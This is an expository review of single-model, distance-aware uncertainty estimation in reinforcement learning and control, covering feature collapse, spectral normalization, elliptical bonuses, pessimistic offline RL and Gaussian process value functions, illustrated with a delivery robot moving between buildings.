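# Single-model distance-aware uncertainty in reinforcement learning and control

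## What a distance-aware score is and how a controller uses it

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Modern versions rely on neural networks, which produce an output for every input, even one unlike anything in the training data. A distance-aware score is a number, computed alongside that output, that grows with the input's distance from the training data under a chosen distance measure. A controller can use the score to avoid unfamiliar actions, to seek them out, or to stop and hand control to a person.

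The usual way to estimate this kind of uncertainty is to train several networks separately, as an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. A single-model estimator needs only one network, which can greatly reduce computation. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, attached such an estimator to a simulated robot's control network and scored the network's inputs up to about 50 times faster than a two-network ensemble. It is much less clear whether scores computed this quickly are reliable enough for deciding when a machine should stop or defer.

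### A robot that changes buildings

Suppose a delivery robot learns to carry parcels in building A and then works in building B. Its state, s, is the information it has about its situation at a given moment, such as a camera image, its speed and its place on a map. Its action, a, is a motor command. Each action brings a reward, r, perhaps +10 for delivering a parcel and −100 for a collision. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

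A collision may come several seconds after the bad turn that caused it, so the robot also needs to estimate long-run consequences. The value function, Q(s,a), is the expected sum of discounted future rewards after taking action a in state s. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below one, once for every step of delay. Some controllers also learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.

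The robot may learn by trial and error in building A. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead learns from a fixed dataset, such as a year of human-operated drives, and cannot test its guesses. Suppose building B has glass doors, a ramp and a polished floor, all absent from building A.

### Ignorance, noise and error

The robot's uncertainty about the polished floor is epistemic, meaning that it comes from too little data and more drives on that floor would remove it. People also step out of offices at irregular moments. More drives would teach the robot how often this happens, but it still couldn't predict when the next person will appear. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from noise in the world itself, is called aleatoric. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) gives an example of epistemic uncertainty, in which a car model tuned for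 normal driving is used on an icy road.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch et al., 2021) offers a practical test of epistemic uncertainty, which should be high at an input the model has not seen and fall once that input is added to the training set and the model is updated. Distance to the training data passes this test almost by definition, which is the main reason to use it.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that the split between the two kinds of uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its inputs. For example, skidding on a damp floor looks like noise if the robot's camera cannot detect moisture, but the robot can learn to predict it once it has a moisture sensor.

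A second distinction, between novelty and error, matters more for safety, because distance measures only novelty. The robot may cross a brightly painted corridor in building B without trouble, since paint has no effect on driving. It may also keep clipping a corner in building A that it has passed hundreds of times. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue on these grounds that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it discards wrong predictions, rather than by whether it detects unfamiliar inputs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to aircraft landing. They keep separate monitors for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, and for inputs on which the particular model fails.

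Novelty only partly predicted error when Keller and colleagues disturbed a simulated robot's inputs in various ways. They compared how well their score detected each disturbance with how much the disturbance reduced the robot's success rate, and found a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79. But among disturbances that their best score detected almost perfectly, the drop in success ranged from under 20 percentage points to complete failure, and some changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well lowered success by about 40 points. These figures depend on which disturbances they chose.

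### From distance to a score

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, gave the idea a formal definition, and Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, refined it. A model is distance-aware if some summary of its output has the form

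u(x) = v(d(x, training data)),

where v is a function that only ever increases and d is the average distance from x to the training inputs. An ordinary classifier lacks this property. Its confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, so an input very far from all the data can get a very confident answer.

Because this definition averages the distance to all the training data, it can rate an untried input as no farther from the data than a familiar one. Suppose half of the robot's drives were at 0.5 metres per second and half at 1.5. The average distance to the data is 0.5 from a speed of 0.5, and also 0.5 from a speed of 1.0, which the robot has never driven. With squared distances, as in the 2020 version, the untried speed is even closer to the data than the familiar one. The practical methods avoid this problem because their scores depend mainly on the nearest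 training points.

Raw distance between camera images is a poor measure of the differences that matter to a controller, since a change of lighting alters every pixel while a glass door alters few. Practical scores therefore use the distance between features. A feature map h, which is most of the network, turns the input into a vector, and a final layer computes the output from that vector. The score is the distance between these vectors, so it depends on which information about the input h preserves.

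### Feature collapse

Suppose that only the clear distance ahead and the speed helped to predict reward in building A. Training may then produce a feature map that keeps these two and drops the rest.

- In building A: carpet, 3 metres clear, 1 metre per second. The feature vector is (3, 1).
- In building B: wet polished floor, 3 metres clear, 1 metre per second. The feature vector is again (3, 1).

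Any score computed from the features is the same for both states. The first state is in the training data, so the score is low, and the robot drives onto the wet floor without warning. A better threshold or final layer can't help, because the features no longer distinguish the two states. This problem, where a network maps different inputs to nearly the same feature vector, is called feature collapse.

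Feature collapse is a normal product of training. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a network can often predict better on its training distribution by discarding much of its input. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) found a stronger pressure toward collapse in networks trained together with a Gaussian process, a statistical model described below, because one term of the training objective improves as the feature vectors line up. In that paper's two-dimensional demonstration, an unconstrained network squeezed the plane onto a line, and a point far from all the data landed on top of one of the classes.

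The same work measured the damage on images, training on one set of photographs and using pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. It reported AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One method scored 0.498 with an unconstrained network and 0.959 with a constrained one. Accuracy on familiar images was similar, at 93.6% and 95.7%, so the usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. The two networks also differed in architecture, and a second method fell only to 0.876 without the constraint, so 0.498 is a bad case and may not be typical.

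In a milder example, Keller and colleagues shifted a robot's sensor reading of its gripper position by 3 centimetres. A score computed on the raw position reading detected every shift, with an AUROC of 1.00. A score computed on the network's combined features, after averaging and compression, had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

### Spectral normalization and the distance bound

The standard defence limits how much the feature map can stretch or shrink distances. The largest singular value of a weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W can multiply a vector's length. Spectral normalization computes an estimate λ̂ of this value at every training step and replaces W by cW/λ̂ if λ̂ exceeds a chosen limit c.

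On its own this prevents only excessive stretching. A matrix of zeros passes the test easily and collapses everything. Protection against shrinking comes from residual layers, which add their input back to their output: h_l(x) = x + g_l(x). Suppose that g_l stretches distances by at most a factor α below one. Two inputs a distance d apart then start with a gap of d, and g_l can cancel at most αd of it, so a gap of at least (1 − α)d survives. By the same reasoning the gap can grow to at most (1 + α)d. Over L − 1 such layers the factors multiply:

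(1 − α)^(L−1) · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)^(L−1) · d(x, x′).

As long as the left side is above zero, two different inputs cannot share a feature vector, so the carpet and the wet floor have different feature vectors.

With ten layers and α = 0.1, the bound guarantees that distances shrink to no less than 35% of their original size. With α = 0.5, the guarantee falls to about 0.1%, which is almost no constraint. But a small α pushes every layer towards copying its input, and such a network learns little. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and treat c as a setting to tune. They also note that strict preservation is impossible once the network compresses a large input into a smaller vector, because the proof needs input and features of equal dimension. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalization, a common rescaling step between layers, can stretch distances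 by a factor of up to about 12 unless it is also subject to the limit.

For real networks, then, the bound is a reason to expect good behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. In line with this, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that combining spectral normalization with residual connections reduces collapse, and credited most of the effect to the residual connections. The bound also preserves whatever distance the designer starts with. Spectral normalization uses straight-line distance, which for camera images means comparing pixels, with the same problems as before.

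### Three ways to read the features

Once the features keep inputs apart, a Gaussian process (GP) head can turn them into a score. This final layer returns a mean and a variance, and the variance is small near the training inputs and rises to a ceiling far from them. Liu and colleagues combined a GP head with spectral normalization in the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). An exact GP is too slow for large datasets, so SNGP passes the features through a fixed set of random cosine functions and fits a Bayesian linear model on top. The network trains as usual, and during the last pass over the data SNGP builds a matrix that records which directions in feature space the data covered. Computing the variance for a new input then takes one run of the network and one matrix product.

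The shortcut can make SNGP overconfident where it has no data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SNGP on a problem with a gap in the middle of the data. With a thousand training points, its uncertainty was suitably high inside the gap. With a million, its uncertainty there was as low as anywhere else, although none of the extra points fell in the gap. A finite set of cosine functions can represent only a limited amount of uncertainty, and enough data anywhere removes it. The alternative from van Amersfoort and colleagues summarizes the data by a small set of representative points and remained uncertain in the gap, though Liu and colleagues report that a GP of that general type behaved badly between clusters in their tests.

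Feature density is simpler. Mukhoti and colleagues train a normal classifier with spectral normalization, then fit a Gaussian to the features of each class and treat low density as high uncertainty. On the same image task, this method reached an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks. A controller's data usually isn't divided into classes, though, and a single Gaussian fitted to the two speeds in the earlier example would peak at 1.0, giving the lowest uncertainty to a speed the robot has never driven.

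Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of the data. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses the average distance from a state-action pair to the 10 closest pairs in the dataset:

u(s,a) = (1/10) Σ ‖φ(s,a) − φ_j‖,

where φ(s,a) is the feature vector of the pair and the φ_j are its ten nearest neighbours. Raw distances differ widely between tasks, so the method rescales them before use.

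These scores detect unfamiliar images about as well as ensembles do, but they are less good at tracking how wrong the model is. Postels and colleagues found them poorly calibrated to the model's actual performance when images degraded gradually. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that distance in a classifier's features is the wrong quantity even for detecting novelty. Its classifier was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require learning what separates a dog from a cat, and a distance score on its features detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The same objection applies to robots when the training task did not require the network to represent the thing that changed.

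### Penalty, bonus and gate

A controller can use the score u in three ways, and the same mistake in u costs something different in each.

In offline learning, u serves as a penalty. The learner replaces the reward r with r − λu, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. This is a form of pessimism, which means choosing actions by a lower estimate of their value. Pessimism is needed because a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate will favour overestimates. For example, if the dataset contains no drive above 1.5 metres per second, the network's estimate for 3 metres per second is a guess, and the learner will favour that speed if the guess is too high. If u is too high for a harmless action, the robot stays slower than it could be, and no new data arrives to correct this. It is worse for u to be too low for a bad action, because training searches the whole range of actions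 for places where the reward looks high and the penalty small, and a few such places are enough to mislead the learner.

During exploration, the score is added to the reward instead of subtracted, so the robot learns from r + βu, where β sets the strength of the bonus. A falsely high score tends to correct itself, because the robot goes to the polished floor and collects data, and the score falls. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) lists this fall among the properties that any such estimate should have. It also notes that an explorer learns little from noisy regions, so a score that mixes noise with ignorance can keep the robot in front of a flickering screen indefinitely. A falsely low score may cause the robot to miss a shortcut. All of this assumes that the robot can explore safely, but a collision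 with a glass door could prevent it from making a second visit.

A gate is a rule that hands control to a person or a fallback controller when u passes a threshold. If the score is too high, operators get needless calls and complain about them. If it is too low, the robot drives on, the log shows an ordinary trip, and the trip usually ends well. People discover the error only if there is an accident or somebody checks the trips on which the robot didn't call for help. Because scores that are too low are harder to notice than scores that are too high, good performance in exploration is weak evidence that a score is fit for a gate.

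These uses also place different requirements on the score. A gate only requires a score that ranks dangerous states above safe ones, and a sensible threshold. A penalty or bonus is added to the reward, so the size of the score matters too, and a score that ranks every state correctly can still be ten times too large.

### Why control is harder than classifying images

Most of the methods above come from image classification, where each training image has a fixed label. In value learning, the targets change during training. A standard method trains Q(s,a) towards the target r + γ max Q′(s′,a′), where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and Q′ is an older copy of the same network that is repeatedly replaced during training. Charpentier and colleagues describe this as close to ordinary regression, except that the robot's own exploration selects the targets. An input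 near the training data is therefore near points whose targets were themselves estimates. For example, the robot may have entered the lift in building A a thousand times, but the value of that familiar action depends on an upper floor the robot has never seen. The features also shift during training and can lose some of their independent directions, so distances measured at different times may not be comparable.

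The other difficulty is that a policy, unlike an image classifier, affects its own future inputs. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes how errors compound in robots that learn by copying demonstrations. Small errors carry a robot into states that no demonstration contains, where it makes larger ones. A monitor can look ahead to catch this drift early. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a learned dynamics model to predict the states a plan would reach, and flags those outside the value function's training data. The reliability of these flags depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions.

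*How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets and Metz, 2022) considers uncertainty and out-of-distribution states less well defined in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, especially for methods that learn only from what the current policy does. For example, a corridor that a robot used daily in its first week but has avoided since is familiar if all its past experience counts, but unfamiliar if only the current policy's experience does.

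Five kinds of evidence bear on whether a controller should trust such a score. Proofs give guarantees, but mostly for fixed features, and a deep network's features change during training. Benchmark experiments show whether a controller gets more reward with the score than without it, but this can happen even when the score is a poor measure of error. Direct measurement compares the score with the actual error on each input. Tests under optimization pressure check whether the score still tracks the error once a policy trains against it. Handoff trials, in simulation and on real machines, come closest to the decision itself, but they are few and cover only the failures their designers thought to stage.

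## Proofs for linear features, and the same bonus on neural features

The best-understood distance-aware score comes from linear regression. It needs only one model, and under certain assumptions it provably bounds the model's error. Researchers also compute it on the last layer of neural networks, where most of those assumptions fail.

### Linear decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a control problem, consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The proofs below assume episodes of H steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and no discounting, so every value lies between 0 and H.

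An MDP is linear if there is a known feature map φ, turning each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers, such that

r(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ and P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s′).

The learner knows φ but not θ or μ. The condition on P is the more demanding one, because it requires the whole distribution over next states to be linear in the same d features. Under these conditions, every policy has a linear value function, Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀw, so the learner only has to estimate w. Any problem with finitely many states and actions qualifies, since φ can have one entry for each state-action pair, but d may then be very large.

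### Deriving the elliptical score

Ridge regression estimates w from data. Each past step i supplies a feature vector φᵢ and a target yᵢ, which is the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The method picks the w that minimizes

Σ(yᵢ − φᵢᵀw)² + λ‖w‖²,

where λ > 0 keeps the weights small. The solution is ŵ = Λ⁻¹Σφᵢyᵢ, with Λ = λI + Σφᵢφᵢᵀ.

Suppose that the targets really are linear, yᵢ = φᵢᵀw + εᵢ, with independent noise of variance one. Substituting this into the solution gives the prediction error at any feature vector φ:

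φᵀŵ − φᵀw = φᵀΛ⁻¹Σφᵢεᵢ − λφᵀΛ⁻¹w.

The noise term has a standard deviation of at most √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), the elliptical score. The other term, which comes from shrinking the weights, is at most √λ‖w‖ times this score. The score is also the Bayesian posterior standard deviation of the predicted value when w has a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ.

Suppose the delivery robot has 100 samples from a corridor, each with the feature vector (1,0), and one from a loading bay, with the feature vector (0,1). With λ = 1, Λ is a diagonal matrix with entries 101 and 2.

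- Corridor: √(1/101) ≈ 0.10.
- Loading bay: √(1/2) ≈ 0.71.
- An equal blend of the two, scaled to length one: about 0.5, although the robot has never recorded such a sample.

With one-hot features, where each state-action pair has its own entry, Λ counts visits. A pair that appears N times in the data has the score 1/√(N + λ), or roughly 1/√N. For general features, 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) acts as an effective number of samples in the direction φ. Pseudo-counts extend the same idea to problems with too many states to count visits to each one.

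The score is computed without rewards or targets, so it measures only novelty, not error. It also assumes the linear model holds in gaps between the data. For the robot that drove 50 times each at 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second, using the features (1, speed) and ignoring λ, the score is 0.14 at both familiar speeds, 0.10 at the untried speed of 1.0, and 0.41 at 3.0. The low score at 1.0 is correct if value is a straight-line function of speed, because data on both sides pin down the middle. If the robot's wheels resonate at 1.0, the straight-line assumption fails there and the score is far too low.

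### Optimism: LSVI-UCB

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, used the elliptical score as an exploration bonus. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, works backwards from the last step of the episode before each new episode begins. At every step h it fits ŵ by ridge regression and sets

Q(s,a) = min{φᵀŵ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), H}.

It then plays the episode, always taking the action with the highest Q. If β is large enough, this Q is, with high probability, at least the true optimal value everywhere. An action therefore has a high Q either because it is good or because there is little data on it, and in the second case trying it shrinks the bonus.

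The theorem bounds regret, the total gap between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the policies the learner used. With λ = 1 and β proportional to dH, up to a logarithmic factor, regret after T steps is at most about √(d³H³T) with high probability. Because this grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step goes to zero. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) later cut the bound by a factor of about √(dH) by giving noisy samples less weight in the regression, which matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

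The regression targets contain the estimated value of the next state, which the algorithm computed from the same data, so the errors are not independent noise as in the derivation above. The same problem arises with neural networks. For linear features, Jin and colleagues solve it by proving that the error is small for every value function the algorithm could produce. The set of these functions is manageable because φ is fixed and only ŵ, β and Λ vary.

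These guarantees are about rates and give little help with actual sample sizes. The same theorem implies that about d³H⁴/ε² samples suffice to find a policy within ε of the best. With 512 features, 100 steps and ε = 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, this is roughly 10¹⁴ samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Small departures from linearity also weaken the guarantee. If the true rewards and transition probabilities are only within ζ of a linear model, the regret bound gains a term of about ζdHT. Regret can never exceed T here, so the bound is uninformative unless ζ is below roughly 1/(dH), or 0.00002 in this example. A learner may do much better than its bound, but the proof gives no reason to expect that.

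### Pessimism: PEVI

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) presents pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), an offline algorithm that is nearly the same as LSVI-UCB but subtracts the elliptical score instead of adding it. Ying Jin led this work, and Chi Jin led the work on LSVI-UCB.

They call the learner's tendency to favour overestimates spurious correlation, because the policy and the estimation errors come from the same data. Suppose the corridor is worth 0.5 on average and the loading bay 0, and samples of both have noise with standard deviation one. The robot has 100 samples of the corridor and one of the loading bay. If it compares the averages, it picks the loading bay about 31% of the time, when that single sample happens to be high. If it first subtracts twice the elliptical score from each average, the rate falls to about 4%.

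For a linear MDP, with λ = 1 and β of the same form as in LSVI-UCB, PEVI's policy falls short of the best policy by at most

2β Σₕ E[√(φ(sₕ,aₕ)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(sₕ,aₕ))]

with high probability. The sum runs over the H steps, and the expectation is over the states and actions that the *best* policy would visit. Gaps elsewhere in the data do no harm. If the dataset covers the best route well, the shortfall shrinks like one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes, even if the people who drove the robot mostly took worse routes. If the best route is missing from the data, the bound is useless. No algorithm could do much better: Ying Jin and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound with the same sum in it, smaller only by a factor of order β.

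The result rests on these assumptions:

- The MDP is linear in a feature map that the learner knows in advance.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, feature vectors have length at most one, and episodes have a fixed length.
- The data are "compliant", meaning that the recorded rewards and next states come from the same MDP in which the policy will run. The recorded actions can be arbitrary, even adversarial.
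- β is large enough for the penalty to exceed the estimation error.

There is no assumption that the data cover all states and actions, which earlier theory usually needed.

Part of the proof is close to the guarantee a gate needs. It shows that, with high probability, β times the elliptical score bounds the error of a single backup for every state and action at once. A backup computes one value from the estimated values of the next states. Bounding the error in long-run value from these single-backup errors takes further work.

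Compliance is the condition most likely to fail when a robot changes buildings. If φ gives carpet and wet floor the same features, those features lead to different next states in building B, so the robot is in a different MDP and the theorem no longer applies.

A more common problem is the size of β, which depends on a constant c that the theorem leaves unspecified. With c = 1, two features, ten steps, 101 recorded episodes and 95% confidence, β is about 67. The penalty is then 6.7 for the corridor and 48 for the loading bay, although no value can exceed 10. Getting the bound on the shortfall below 1 would take about 3.5 million samples of the right action at every step. In practice, people tune β to a smaller value and give up the guarantee. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), which concerns medical treatment decisions, found PEVI highly sensitive to this constant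 in a toy example.

### The same formula on a neural network

A value network usually ends in a linear layer, so its output already has the form Q(s,a) = wᵀφ(s,a), where φ is the activations of the last hidden layer. One can therefore run the training data through the network, sum the outer products of these activations to get Λ, and compute the elliptical score as before. SNGP does something very similar with random cosine functions of the features. A formula for updating the inverse of Λ after each new sample avoids repeated matrix inversions, and for a few hundred features the whole computation takes very little compute compared with training a second network.

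*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced E3B, a successful exploration method built on neural features. E3B is meant for settings where every episode takes place in a new environment, such as a freshly generated dungeon or a different house. Three existing methods for such settings all included a count of how often the agent had seen the current state during the episode, which was treated as a minor detail. When Henaff and colleagues removed the count, all three failed to learn. But the count is uninformative when no state repeats exactly, for instance because the observation includes a clock.

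E3B replaces the count with φᵀC⁻¹φ, where C is the counterpart of Λ but is reset at the start of each episode. This bonus has no square root, so in the one-hot case it falls like 1/N instead of 1/√N. The features come from a separate network, trained to infer the agent's action from the states before and after it. This training does little to make the network represent things the agent can't influence, such as the clock.

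On 16 tasks from MiniHack, a suite of small dungeon games with rare rewards, E3B clearly beat the other methods overall. A method that counted map positions did very well on the nine navigation tasks but failed on all seven that required using objects or other skills, while another that counted text messages showed the opposite pattern. E3B did well on both kinds without being told what to count. It also matched earlier methods on a first-person shooting game. In photorealistic simulations of houses, it uncovered more of unseen floor plans than three other methods, though each method had only three training runs.

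Henaff and colleagues also tested variants of E3B that are closer to the theory or to a controller's own network. They replaced the trained features with those of a fixed random network or of the policy network, and they tried accumulating C over the agent's whole lifetime. Each change made the results significantly worse. So the formula alone does not explain E3B's success, and the policy network's features were not good enough here. The lifetime variant resembles a gate, which needs to compare the present with all past data. Its poor results may be due more to these tasks, where every episode is a new level, than to the score. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) follows up by combining E3B's bonus with three lifetime bonuses, using both addition and multiplication.

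Features that suit exploration may also be wrong for safety. A person walking across the robot's path does not help to infer the robot's last motor command, so E3B's features could leave that person out. These results also all measure rewards or ground covered, and none compares the bonus with the error of a value estimate.

### The link to ensembles

*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) connects the elliptical score to ensembles. Its ensemble method, PBRL, trains ten value networks and penalizes an action by the standard deviation of their estimates.

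The argument starts from Bayesian linear regression. With fixed features, Gaussian noise of variance one and a Gaussian prior on the weights, the variance of Q given the data is exactly φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. An ensemble of bootstrapped models roughly samples from this posterior distribution, so the spread of its estimates approximates the elliptical score. With one-hot features, the spread is again about 1/√(N + λ). Bai and colleagues prove the variance formula, but they rely on earlier work to treat the ensemble as an approximation of the posterior.

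In the linear case, the ensemble uses more computation to estimate a quantity that a single matrix gives directly. On neural networks, the single-matrix score is not necessarily a substitute for the ensemble, because each member learns its own features and their disagreement can also capture uncertainty about which features are right. An elliptical score on one network treats that network's features as fixed, so it can't distinguish inputs that have the same features. In an ensemble of ten networks, some members may still distinguish them.

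In linear regression, the λ‖w‖² term keeps estimates sensible far from the data. Bai and colleagues found that for an ensemble of deep networks, the equivalent penalty on the weights was not enough, and neither was spectral normalization. However, their networks were plain stacks of fully connected layers, so the lower distance bound for residual networks did not apply. They succeeded by generating unfamiliar actions during training and lowering the values of those actions in proportion to the ensemble's disagreement. Their theorem for this method covers the linear case and requires the true target values for the unfamiliar actions, which are not available in practice.

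### Where the proofs stop

Both proofs require φ to be fixed before the data arrive. A deep network learns φ from the training data so that the targets are approximately linear in φ. The linear model then fits the training points whether or not it holds elsewhere, but the score is calculated as if the data had been used only to estimate ŵ. The proof technique in LSVI-UCB would have to cover every feature map the network could have learned, a far larger set than it covers when φ is fixed.

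The features also move during training, which can make an accumulated Λ meaningless. Suppose an update swaps the robot's two features, so that the corridor is now (0,1) and the loading bay (1,0). If the network also swaps its output weights, its predictions stay exactly the same. But if Λ still holds the old sums, the corridor now scores 0.71 and the loading bay 0.10. Recomputing Λ from stored data fixes this, but requires a full pass over the data after each change. The problem is milder for a gate, since the designer can finish training, freeze the network and compute Λ once.

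Freezing the features doesn't help if they have already lost information. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) found that value networks tend to lose information when they train on their own estimates of the next state's value. This is called bootstrapping, and is unrelated to the bootstrapped ensembles above. The paper measured effective rank, the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the sum of the feature matrix's singular values. In offline training on Atari games, the networks had 512 features but ended with an effective rank of only 20 to 100.

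Their controls suggest that bootstrapping causes the drop in rank. The rank still fell with four times as much data, with a network restarted from scratch at every round, and when the network only evaluated a fixed policy. It did not collapse when the network learned from the actual sums of later rewards. In online training, the rank fell more steeply with more training steps per step of experience. Kumar and colleagues also prove, for simplified models of a network, that repeated bootstrapping reduces rank.

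Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that could keep collecting new data and found that feature rank declined consistently only in games where rewards are rare. In the worst cases, the features of every state shrank towards zero. A robot trained from a fixed log is in the situation Kumar and colleagues found most harmful, and one rewarded only on delivery is in a similar position to the agents in Lyle and colleagues' games with rare rewards.

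Neither paper computed an elliptical score, but the formula shows how one could fail. A new state whose features point in an unused direction would correctly score high. But a network with few active directions may map new states into those same directions, where Λ is large and the score is low. Shrinking features are a worse problem because the score can never exceed ‖φ‖/√λ. With λ = 1 and feature vectors of length 0.01, it is at most 0.01 for every input. A designer can detect shrinking by checking feature lengths, and can rescale the features or reduce λ, but neither step restores distinctions between states that the network has lost.

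Better training may prevent some of the loss. Kumar and colleagues improved offline Atari results with a penalty on the singular values of the features. Lyle and colleagues had the network keep predicting some of the outputs it produced before training, which helped in sparse-reward games such as Montezuma's Revenge. Both groups report improvements in game performance, but it is an open question whether an uncertainty score on the repaired features would be more accurate.

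### Keeping the features fixed

The other response is to take φ from somewhere else. A fixed random network meets the requirement that φ not depend on the data, and it cannot drift or lose rank. But values need not be linear in random features, and random features did worse than trained ones in E3B. Self-supervised features, like E3B's, avoid bootstrapped targets, but they still change during training and depend on the same data.

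A large pretrained model provides features that are both fixed and rich. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses a language model's own hidden states to compute an elliptical bonus that favours answers different from those already generated. The method, RepExp, needs no extra trained network, and it improved performance in the paper's experiments. The paper also cites an existing proof that exploring with such bonuses saves computation in a simplified setting with frozen features.

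*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes closer to the original theory. It trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers and gives a larger bonus to pairs unlike those already compared. The features are the average last-layer activations of a frozen copy of the model, projected to a fixed dimension. The guarantee assumes that the difference in reward between two answers is linear in these features. If a whole answer counts as one action with one reward, there is no next state to estimate, so the theory doesn't need to assume linear transitions and there is no bootstrapping to cause rank loss. Neither simplification applies to a robot that has to plan over many steps.

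What a score can detect also depends on how the method builds Λ. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adapts RepExp by projecting the hidden states to 256 dimensions and scoring each answer against the other answers to the same prompt in the current batch. This rewards variety, but Λ does not include the model's training data, so if all the answers differ from that data in the same way, they all get low scores.

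## Gaussian process value functions and deep kernels

Gaussian processes (GPs) don't need the fixed list of features that the elliptical score requires. One way of applying GPs to rewards also tracks uncertainty in the next state's value, whereas the elliptical score treats the estimate of that value as if the robot had observed it.

The designer of a GP chooses a kernel k(x,x′) instead of features. The kernel gives the prior covariance between the values of two states. If the covariance is high, learning the value of one state reveals a lot about the other. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, σ_f² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), where σ_f² is the prior variance and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The kernel φ(x)ᵀφ(x′)/λ, with a noise variance of one, reproduces the elliptical score exactly.

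### Inferring values from rewards

A robot observes rewards, not values. But the value of a state is its expected reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so each reward is a noisy measurement of a difference between two values:

R(xᵢ) = V(xᵢ) − γV(xᵢ₊₁) + N(xᵢ,xᵢ₊₁).

Engel, Mannor and Meir (2003), in *Bayes Meets Bellman*, built Gaussian process temporal-difference learning (GPTD) on this equation. V is the value function of one fixed policy, with a GP prior of mean zero, and N is Gaussian noise. For a whole sequence of steps the equations become r = HV + N, where each row of H has a 1 for the current state, a −γ for the next one and zeros elsewhere. The posterior mean and variance at any state x are then

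v̂(x) = k(x)ᵀHᵀ(HKHᵀ + Σ)⁻¹r,

p(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀHᵀ(HKHᵀ + Σ)⁻¹Hk(x).

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of visited states, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each visited state, and Σ is the noise covariance.

Suppose the delivery robot drives from a corridor into a lift and receives one reward. The values of the corridor and the lift have independent priors with variance 1, γ is 0.9 and the noise variance is 0.1. H is the single row (1, −0.9), so HKHᵀ + Σ = 1 + 0.81 + 0.1 = 1.91.

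- Corridor: the variance falls from 1 to 1 − 1/1.91 ≈ 0.48.
- Lift: the variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.81/1.91 ≈ 0.58.

If the trip had ended in the corridor, with no next state, the same reward would have cut the corridor's variance to 0.09. Most of the remaining 0.48 comes from uncertainty about the lift's value. Repeating the step a thousand times averages out the noise but reduces the variance only to 0.45, whereas an elliptical score with one entry per state would fall to about 0.03 after the same thousand repetitions. GPTD therefore correctly handles a familiar action whose value depends on somewhere the robot has never been, while simple novelty scores do not. The values of the corridor and the lift also become correlated, so later data from the upper floor would reduce the variance of both.

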